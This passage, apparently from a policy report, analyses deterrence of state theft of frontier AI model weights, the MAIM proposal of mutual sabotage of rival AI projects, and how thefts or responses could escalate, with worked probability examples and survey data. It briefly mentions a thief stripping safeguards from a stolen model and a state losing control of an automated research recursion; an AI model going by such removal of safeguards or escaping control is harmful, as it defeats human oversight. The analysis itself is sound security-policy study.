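Nye expects a major military or intelligence agency to get through most defences, given time and effort, but thinks that defence and the threat of punishment together can still change its calculations. Without the threat, a laboratory would have to cut the attacker's chance of success to 5 per cent to protect the model worth 10. With it, 35 per cent is enough. For the model worth 100, the threat raises the chance the laboratory can tolerate only from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent, so it would need extremely good security either way.

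Better security also makes punishment more likely. Detailed access records help investigators notice a theft and trace it, and if a laboratory can keep out criminals, investigators have fewer suspects to consider. Suppose the model is worth 10 to a thief, and punishment would set the thief back by 10. New defences cut the chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent, raise the chance of punishment from 30 to 40 per cent and double the cost of the operation from 0.5 to 1. The thief would then expect to gain 3 and lose 5, instead of gaining 5 and losing 3.5.

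Defences fail to deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying, since, as Mueller observes, such an attacker has little reason to hold back, however poor the chances of success. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a thief who makes 14 attempts has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the leading state hacking groups can make many more. A laboratory therefore needs to ensure that a failed attempt sets the thief back, for example by finding the intruder's tools and sharing their signatures with other companies, so that the thief has to build new ones.

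Mueller notes that a defender pays for most of its protection up front and may gain little if it leaves a weak point that an attacker can target. Threats cost less until someone tests them, which makes them attractive to governments. Better defences would also require AI developers to spend more. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Mahmood (2026) argues that developers underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft falls on the country rather than on them. Congress has told the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI, but according to Mahmood the law sets no deadline for applying them and covers only direct military contractors.

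The figures above suggest that public money or binding standards for the laboratories should come before Mahmood's proposal that the government "go on offense" against Chinese theft. Fedasiuk reaches a similar conclusion about distillation. He argues that sanctions can raise its cost and reduce its scale but will not stop a determined laboratory, so they should be a backstop to the companies' own defences.

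### A national deterrence strategy

The most developed proposal for deterring weight theft appears in *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda written mainly by people from RAND and the security company Irregular. The team began with five interviews and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. They then brought together 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

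A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage narrowly ranked first for importance. The researchers converted the scores to a scale on which a 5 counted for 100 points and a 4 for only 10. The strategy averaged 46.89, and sharing government intelligence about threats with the laboratories averaged 46.75. Judging from the published average, only nine of the 14 participants appear to have scored the strategy, and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the strategy's average would have dropped by ten points and it would have ranked seventh. The participants also disagreed about it more than about the average project.

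The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which accounted for the effort required and the work already under way. It scored 0.18, compared with 2.29 for the leading project, a shared library of security advice. Getting several government departments to agree on a policy is slow, and no office is in charge of doing so. The ranking shows that some experienced people consider a deterrence strategy important, but it is weak evidence that one should come before better defences. Irregular sells security assessments, so some of the authors have a commercial interest in other recommendations on the list, though not an obvious one in this strategy.

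*AI Security Priorities* proposes that independent researchers first work out principles for a graduated response, including how severely a government should respond to the theft of weights, the sabotage of a data centre, an attack on a supplier or the coercion of a laboratory's staff. Officials would then use this work to write a detailed internal policy, most of it classified, on what the government would do, including if the accused state denied responsibility. They would also publish a shorter, deliberately less specific statement for foreign governments.

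The United States might retaliate for a theft even if it has not prepared, which is a reason to prepare. If it retaliates without having warned anyone beforehand, it will run the risks of escalation without having had any chance to deter the theft. An agreed policy would also save time, because officials would not have to begin debating their options on the day they learned of the loss. The agenda aims only to make hostile acts less frequent and less severe, which is realistic.

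### Red lines and ambiguity

A red line is a public warning that a particular act will bring a serious response. *AI Security Priorities* warns that rigid commitments can narrow a government's options or push it to escalate. President Obama faced this problem after saying in August 2012 that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with nerve gas near Damascus. Obama asked Congress to authorise strikes, found little support, and accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

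Syria surrendered its declared stockpile, so the threat achieved something. But Obama had to choose between launching an attack that few Americans wanted and appearing to back down, and Syria later used chemical weapons again. A president who had promised to bomb any data centre that ran a stolen model would face a worse choice, because China has nuclear weapons.

A rival can also learn from a precise threat what it can do safely. Nye warns that if a state sets out its steps of escalation in detail, an opponent may act just below the threshold for the next one. If Washington promised severe sanctions for stealing complete weights, a thief might take training code instead, or copy an unfinished version of the model. A policy that covers any serious theft of frontier AI technology leaves fewer gaps.

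A government that publicly warns against stealing AI systems it calls strategic assets may also signal to foreign intelligence services that the systems are worth stealing and that it fears they are vulnerable. This risk is small for the leading American laboratories, whose value is already obvious. It would be greater if the government listed the particular projects it meant to protect, since the list might reveal a secret project or imply that stealing the others would go unpunished.

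Vague threats also have a drawback, because a thief will judge them by what the government did last time. The public statement should at least make clear that the government will respond to state theft of frontier models, including failed attempts, by means of its own choosing. The government can tell Beijing about particular penalties in private, where neither side is under pressure to look tough in public. None of this will be convincing unless the government carries out the smaller threats it has already made.

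### Can constant theft only be contested?

Some scholars doubt that threats can deter everyday hacking. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a state should contest its rivals' operations rather than wait for them to hold back. This approach is known as persistent engagement.

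The formula shows why they may be right about small thefts. Suppose a stolen document is worth 0.1, the thief has a 50 per cent chance of getting it, the operation costs 0.01 and the chance of punishment is 1 per cent. To deter the theft, the victim would have to threaten a penalty of 4, which is 40 times the value of the document, and nobody would believe such a threat. The victim would do better to keep closing the thief's routes into the network, which makes each theft harder and more expensive without any threat.

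States can contest small thefts and still try to deter large ones. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye argues that states do not have to choose between deterrence and a more offensive doctrine. He compares deterring hackers to deterring crime, which governments can reduce but never eliminate. He also quotes another scholar, Jon Lindsay: "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". Lindsay expects sophisticated rivals to keep attacking targets that are important but not the most important.

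Model weights probably belong among those targets for now. Their theft is serious enough to justify sanctions, but not force. A government can more credibly threaten to punish what the thief does afterwards. If the thief used the copy to shut down hospitals, the harm would be visible, allies would be more willing to help, and a severe response would be easier to justify. The thief would also have less to gain by attacking than by quietly using the model for research. So a threat that failed to prevent the theft could still limit how the thief uses the model.

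## How does theft figure in proposals for deterrence by mutual sabotage?

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a kind of deterrence meant to stop any state from getting far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. Threats to punish model theft have nearly the opposite aim, which is to protect a lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage would make every state hold back. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could have destroyed the other even after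 suffering a nuclear attack.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a stand-off in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, as both a forecast and a recommendation. It predicts that governments will drift into this stand-off anyway, and recommends that they manage it so that it does not end in war. Theft complicates the forecast, because a state that can steal a rival's best model has less reason to sabotage it.

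### When would sabotage begin?

Hendrycks and Khoja, who answered the paper's critics later in 2025, give the clearest example of a project that would justify sabotage. They call it an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country with a lead of a few months could then pull far ahead of others, or lose control of what it was building. Research by humans who merely use AI tools would not justify sabotage.

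States would start by spying on a rival's AI project. If they judged it dangerous, they would try covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and then open cyberattacks. Next they would physically attack data centres or their power supply, and finally targets unrelated to AI. Barnett and Scher add AI chip supply chains to the list of targets. Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds assassinating researchers and using nuclear weapons to the possible steps, though he considers both much less likely than cyberattacks. Escalating slowly would give the racing state several chances to stop and let the saboteur see whether mild measures were enough.

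To keep the stand-off stable, governments would tell one another which projects they feared and how they might respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers. Inspections would gradually replace some of the spying. Governments would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher think the regime would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage enough of the other's work, but they think governments could strengthen both abilities.

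In his review for IAPS, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM will slow American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three of his own guesses: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, China would sabotage American projects effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down. A reader who commented on the review reached about 60 per cent for mild sabotage and 17 per cent for the extreme kind.

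### What would a theft do to the balance?

A state has to know how advanced a rival's project is before it can decide whether to sabotage it. Its spies might read test results, employees' messages or plans for new data centres. They could also copy the model and test it themselves, but the victim could not tell whether they wanted to measure the model or use it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold sees only "a fine line" between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets to get ahead. The line is easier to draw for weights than for most secrets, because a state that takes them probably means to run them. A copied model does not show how many AI systems are working on its successor, so an agency that wanted to know whether a recursion had begun would learn more from the laboratory's records.

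A state that stole a frontier model might catch up by running it, without sabotaging its rival. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. In that case neither country would gain the overwhelming lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, but warns that states might be quick to attack in a crisis even if their fears of a first strike were unfounded.

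Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer the point about theft, but they do answer Wildeford and Delaney's broader doubt about large leads, arguing that a recursion could turn a few months' advantage into an overwhelming one. Suppose a government would resort to sabotage once a rival led by 20 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The leader scores 190 and the laggard 160, so the gap already exceeds that limit. The laggard steals the leader's model and draws level. But the leader has automated its research and now gains 60 points a year, while the laggard, with far fewer chips, gains only 20. The gap returns to 20 points within six months, so the laggard can avoid having to consider sabotage again only if it can keep stealing newer models.

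A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it also narrows the gap between states. Theft and sabotage may be interchangeable for a government that fears domination. But they are very different for a government that fears losing control of AI, because theft creates a second dangerous project instead of slowing the first.

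A theft could make the thief the next target for sabotage. A country that had been years from automating AI research might be able to start as soon as it had a copy of the right model and enough chips. It would know less than the developer about the model's faults, and might remove safeguards to get more work out of it. Other governments would then have two projects to watch, and might have paid little attention to the thief's before the theft. How much they feared the thief's project would depend on whether it had enough chips to build a stronger model, not just to run the copy.

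Hendrycks and Khoja observe that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Perfect security at American laboratories could therefore make such a rival more dangerous. But leaving the weights exposed would be a poor way to reassure Russia, because it would also give Russian hackers a tool for attacking software. Washington could instead offer evidence about what its laboratories were doing.

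### Can a project be secure and exposed at the same time?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their proposal also relies on rival states being able to observe and disrupt one another's projects. A laboratory might meet both demands with defences that stop crime syndicates but not the most determined state operations. Delaney notes in a review for IAPS that a government in favour of MAIM might for this reason choose not to pursue security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. Some companies already promise roughly this level of protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

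Such a compromise would be fragile. States and criminals trade with each other, as the sale of American hacking tools to Operation Zero showed, and a state that stole the weights could lose them to a gang. Criminals also get better at hacking as they gain access to better models, so defences that stop them this year may fail next year. A laboratory that deliberately stayed just ahead of the gangs would have to keep guessing how good they had become.

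The demands conflict less if governments let rivals observe a project without being able to copy it. Inspectors could check how many chips a data centre has and what kind of work the chips are doing without handling the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verifying chip locations and conducting AI-assisted inspections of data centres could eventually supplement espionage. A laboratory could then protect its weights as strongly as it liked and still let rivals confirm that it had not begun an intelligence recursion.

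Strong protection for model weights is compatible with letting rivals monitor a project, provided that they accept inspections, but it is much less compatible with the mild forms of sabotage that are supposed to make missile strikes unnecessary. The network defences that keep a thief from copying a model also keep a saboteur from spoiling its training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became highly resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Governments could leave power supplies and cooling systems exposed, but attacking those is closer to an act of war than corrupting a file.

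Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a line if it needs inspections to know whether the line has been crossed. The state could threaten something else, such as unrelated industries, but its rival would probably treat that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would prefer some mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They may be right about what states would prefer, but a government would still need a way to make its first threat credible.

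### Red lines and false alarms

Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven conditions. They think AI clearly lacks four: an obvious red line, visible warning, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether AI meets the other three, which require that a state could still retaliate after an attack, that its retaliation would work and that it would keep control of its weapons. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could race in small steps and never give its rivals a clear moment to act. Rendall and colleagues think the work coding agents do for AI engineers may already show the early stages of AI speeding up its own development.

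Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with MAD unhelpful, because under MAIM a state disrupts a dangerous project beforehand instead of retaliating afterwards. They say the risk of sabotage would deter a racing state even if it could not identify the saboteur. They propose the recursion as a red line but say deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals appear reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

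Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution is only half convincing, because they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous fault in a data centre cannot convey that warning. The comparison with infrastructure also has a weakness, since everyone notices a power cut, but automated AI research may look from outside like any other heavy use of chips.

Arnold raises this difficulty in a critique of Hendrycks's proposal, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks governments would rely too much on counting chips and data centres, although better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than American ones. Progress could also come in bursts that end before a spy has reported them, and from any of a dozen or more laboratories. If China stockpiled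 chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

Such mistakes could be common. Suppose a government watches 200 foreign AI projects, ten of which are real bids for dominance, and its analysts flag 80 per cent of those ten and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would flag eight dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless projects, about four in five alarms would be correct. In either case, analysts would miss two of the ten dangerous projects.

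Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this would be true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least proposes ways to improve visibility. This is a fair defence of the inspections but a weaker one of the threats, because a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will feel more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm than one that has promised nothing.

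### Would the threats work?

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether anyone would believe threats of sabotage, or give way to them. They argued that a state would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it may as well carry on. Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither side's intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it. He and his co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

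Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than attack an American data centre. Washington could strengthen this deterrent by committing to massive retaliation for any sabotage and hardening its laboratories, though they admit that this would be risky.

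Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard such sabotage as self-defence, think threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know what kind of state they faced. These benefits are real, but more modest than the original promise that threats would deter every state from seeking dominance.

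MIRI's essay supports the modest version. Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. Espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any of those games. A delay is unlikely to deter a government that believes it is competing for permanent security, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor both.

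Abecassis also fears that a recursion could finish before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if those projections proved too optimistic. The two positions are closer than they first appear, and differ mainly over how far states should develop advanced AI before the threat of sabotage applies.

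In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests replacing the threats with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up with the other and make its own systems harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate. If he is right, better protection for weights has no awkward side effects. But if a recursion can produce a sudden leap, either country may break its promise as soon as it has good evidence of one.

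### Would theft itself justify sabotage?

The table applies Abecassis's seven conditions to two possible red lines. The middle column summarises his doubts about a ban on automated AI research. The last column applies the same conditions to a ban on stealing weights, which he does not discuss.

| Condition | Automated AI research | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| A state cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing the line | Probably met, but the line comes very late | Not met, since a state can build its own superintelligence |
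| Others can see when a state crosses it | Doubtful | Often late, and sometimes never |
| States can explain it clearly | Hard, because automation increases gradually | Fairly easy |
| The saboteur is able to carry out the threat | It can delay a project, but probably not stop it | It can disrupt large uses of the copy, but probably not erase it |
| The saboteur is willing to do so | Doubtful for open attacks | More doubtful still, unless the model is exceptional |
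| The threat outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the prize is dominance | Possible for an ordinary model |
| The racing state or thief weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Theft is the easier act to define, but it does not reliably indicate the danger that MAIM addresses. A state could steal an ordinary commercial model without posing that danger, or pose it by building superintelligence on its own. *AI Security Priorities* does propose a response to weight theft itself, but its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, in line with existing American policy on deterring cyberattacks. MAIM would apply to a state that stole a model only if the state used the copy to start a recursion or gain some other overwhelming advantage.

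The victim would have the strongest urge to act and would probably learn of the theft before other governments. But if the United States had the world's only model of this kind and China stole it, the theft would end an American monopoly, and MAIM is meant to prevent such monopolies. An American operation against the Chinese copy would be an attempt to restore the monopoly, so under MAIM's logic China would have a reason to sabotage the American original in return.

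Other governments would have little reason to punish the theft for the victim's sake, and some might welcome it. Russia might prefer two rival superpowers with the same model to only one. An American ally would see the theft differently, but would have to trust Washington's account of what China had taken and what the copy was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja do expect allies to be gravely concerned by any state that begins a recursion, because all of them would suffer if that state lost control.

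The regime would therefore give any capable state grounds to sabotage the thief once there was good evidence that the thief was using the stolen model to design its successor and had enough chips to succeed. The United States would be the most likely to do so. But if its own laboratory was using the original model for the same purpose, every other state would have equal grounds to sabotage the American project.

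## How could a theft or the response to it escalate?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. A theft could cause it before the victim has chosen a response, because a laboratory that finds intruders in its network can't tell at first whether they came to copy the weights or to damage them. If the victim's government then breaks into the thief's network, the thief faces the same uncertainty.

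### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbours into arming too, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to hacking. A precise and damaging cyber operation usually takes long preparation inside the target's network, so a state that wants to be able to disable a rival's systems in a war has to break in during peacetime. States also break in to defend themselves. The NSA, for example, once entered computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their past victims and future targets.

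Whoever discovers an intruder has to guess the intruder's purpose, which can also change. Buchanan notes that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and Saudi Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science likewise says that pressing a key can turn surveillance into an attack, but it also says that spying is unlikely to start a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, who discuss the textbook in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), found no evidence that China had examined this risk carefully.

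A false alarm in 1998 illustrates the problem. During a period of tension with Iraq, American officials found intruders in military logistics and communications networks, and a general worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

### An intruder in a training run

Someone who can copy the weights a laboratory saves during a training run may also be able to alter them. The laboratory might not notice a subtle change until it tests the finished model, and might miss it even then.

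Suppose the laboratory finds an intruder on day 50 of a 100-day training run. It can stop for two weeks to check everything, or carry on. If it carries on and learns at the end that the intruder had sabotaged the run shortly before being found, it has to go back to the files from day 50 and loses 50 days. Stopping therefore loses less time on average if the chance of sabotage is above 28 per cent (14 days divided by 50). If the laboratory fears a fault that its tests would never reveal, it should stop at a much lower probability.

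An intruder who wanted only a copy could still delay the model by two weeks, and the victim's government might see the delay as an attack. This would be more likely if the government already expected rivals to sabotage its AI projects, as advocates of mutual sabotage predict.

The victim can create the same fear. An American agency might enter a Chinese network only to count the copies of a stolen model. But if China kept the model on a military network, its commanders would find American hackers inside systems they would need in a war.

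### What Volt Typhoon shows about reading intent

In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers. The group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, probably in a crisis or war with the United States.

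They relied heavily on the choice of targets. A small water utility holds few secrets that China would want, but cutting off water or power could slow an American military deployment. The hackers also did not look like ordinary spies in how they behaved inside the networks. China denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the American delegation took this as an admission and a warning.

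The United States did not respond with force, even though it believed China was preparing attacks on American infrastructure. The FBI obtained court orders to remove malware from hundreds of privately owned routers that the hackers were using, and the agencies told utilities what to look for. No military crisis was under way, so officials had time to investigate.

An AI laboratory is worth both robbing and sabotaging, so the choice of target is a much weaker clue to an intruder's purpose there. Investigators could also look at where the intruder went, since interest in an old, finished model would suggest theft and interest in the cooling system would suggest sabotage. But during a training run, the newest weights are both the most valuable files to steal and the most damaging to alter, so access to them would be consistent with either purpose.

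### From a theft to a wider conflict

Misreading a rival's intent is most dangerous in a crisis. If China and the United States were close to fighting over Taiwan and Washington found Chinese hackers in a training cluster, it might attack first for fear of losing a military advantage. Buchanan and Cunningham give other reasons leaders might assume the worst. The crisis would already have convinced them that the rival was hostile, surprise could make them angry, and senior officials might not know how routine such intrusions are if the specialists who do know are not present.

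A response can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world and reportedly caused more than $10 billion in damage. Even spying can cause damage. Edward Snowden claimed that an American attempt to spy on Syria accidentally cut off much of the country's internet in 2012, as Buchanan recounted in an interview with Defense One (2017). An operation against a stolen model running on a cloud company's servers could harm the company's other customers, including some in countries that had no part in the theft. The dispute could also spread to trade. In September 2026 China threatened "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

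Publicity can force a government to act. In early 2023, American officials were already tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon when people in Montana photographed it. Members of Congress demanded action, the secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing, and a fighter shot the balloon down. The SolarWinds breach was also spying, and a poll taken after it, reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, found that only 8 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women opposed any retaliation. But half of the women and about a third of the men chose sanctions, and only 13 per cent of the women wanted a physical response. Publicity may therefore make it hard for a government to do nothing, but it may not create much demand for force.

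Finally, the victim may fear that its chance to act is disappearing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A thief can't make that promise while denying that it has the model.

An agency with access to the thief's network has less time to act, because the thief could use the stolen model to find and fix the flaw that lets the agency in. If the chance of the thief fixing the flaw is 25 per cent each month, the agency has a 42 per cent chance of keeping its access for three months. It may press for an early attack even if ministers have not decided what the attack should achieve.

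In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals the weights of an American company's best model, and the US president authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has isolated its main computing site, and both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. The scenario illustrates a possible sequence of events, but it is not evidence that governments would behave this way.

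### How often do cyber operations escalate?

Known cyber operations have seldom escalated. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the victim responded with a cyber operation within a year. Fifty-four of these responses were minor, such as defacing a website. The United States carried out 25 of the other 35, against Russian and Chinese hackers. Retaliation usually matched the severity of the original operation, and spying led to little escalation. None of the responses was rated severe enough to imply deaths or sustained damage to a whole country.

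The dataset leaves out operations that stayed secret, and these counts exclude responses outside cyberspace, such as sanctions. Military responses to hacking are very rare. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) think they are unlikely because cyber operations can do only limited harm. In 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, and in 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. In both cases, the state was already fighting the group it attacked.

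Survey experiments have also found little support for escalation. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of three countries (the United States, Russia and Israel) to advise an imaginary country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether the country could respond with cyber operations.

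| Preferred response | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39.0% | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Respond in proportion | 51.2% | 33.2% | 47.4% |
| Escalate | 9.9% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in every country. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations can even give leaders a way out of a crisis. They cite the events of June 2019, when Iran destroyed an American drone and the United States responded with a cyber operation instead of an air strike. A critique for the Institute for Defense Analyses calls this conclusion an extrapolation, because the research did not directly test whether cyber operations calm a crisis.

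The criticism seems fair. Among the Russians, 53 per cent of those with cyber options chose to de-escalate, compared with 49 per cent of those without, and such a small difference could easily be chance. The results give less support to the idea that cyber operations make peace more likely than to the idea that cyber incidents do not make people much more aggressive. The results were similar in an earlier survey of 800 people, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), in which about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent favoured escalating with offensive cyber operations.

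The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested more directly whether people treat cyberattacks differently. They wrote in Good Authority that they had described to Americans attacks that caused the same deaths or financial losses but were carried out by hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons. People were less willing to retaliate for the cyberattack, and were reluctant to use force even if it had killed thousands. The sample was about 1,000, according to a Washington Post article that appears to cover the same research. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason for the difference is unclear, since people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

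Other experiments suggest that the harm an attack causes still affects support for retaliation. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed news reports of attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation only when a cyberattack had killed people. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans to judge imaginary attacks with varying features. Respondents generally favoured retaliation in kind and chose harsher responses as casualties and damage rose. They chose about the same retaliation for billions of dollars in economic damage as for several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022).

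### Does this apply to a stolen frontier model?

The theft of an ordinary commercial model would probably lead to a similarly restrained response, because it would be spying that killed nobody and the victim would often be unsure at first who did it. That uncertainty should encourage restraint. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found that support for retaliation fell as it became less certain who was responsible, though the effect depended on who the suspect was.

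The evidence is much weaker for the theft of an unreleased model that could shift the balance of power. Valeriano and Jensen's data stop in 2016, before states had any such model to steal. Even for ordinary operations, the true rate of extremely severe responses could be about 1 per cent, although none was found in 272 cases.

Why states have held back in the past matters more than how often they have done so. If they rarely respond to hacking with force because it does limited damage, that reason would apply much less to a theft that gives a rival a major military advantage. Survey respondents who saw billions of dollars in damage as comparable to several deaths might also take the theft of a frontier model very seriously, although its owner would still have the original. But these surveys asked ordinary citizens about hypothetical attacks, while a president would have secret estimates of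 what the thief could do with the model, and advisers who disagreed about them.

Soviet atomic espionage is a partial precedent for a theft that shifts the balance of power. The United States did not attack in response, but it identified the spy Klaus Fuchs too late to stop the Soviet bomb. A government that caught a model thief early might believe it still had time to stop the thief from benefiting.

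The timing of a theft may matter as much as what the thief takes. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times but push states towards war in a severe crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so there was no record of how they would behave in one. In a 2022 article responding to such warnings, Carly Beckerman argued that a cyber security dilemma is highly unlikely because it would require states to act against the logic behind most security strategy. She may be right about most intrusions, but leaders who think they are about to lose a war have stronger reasons to take risks.

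The victim's confidence in its own hackers could be as dangerous as its fear of being hacked. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players, in which some teams could hack a rival's nuclear command systems and some had weaknesses in their own. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapons too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. An agency that was sure it could disable a thief's data centres might also be overconfident and plan a more aggressive attack.

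Stealing a model is unlikely to start a war by itself. The risk rises if the victim responds inside a military network, if the thief uses the model in an attack, or if the theft comes to light when the two countries are already close to fighting.

### Safeguards

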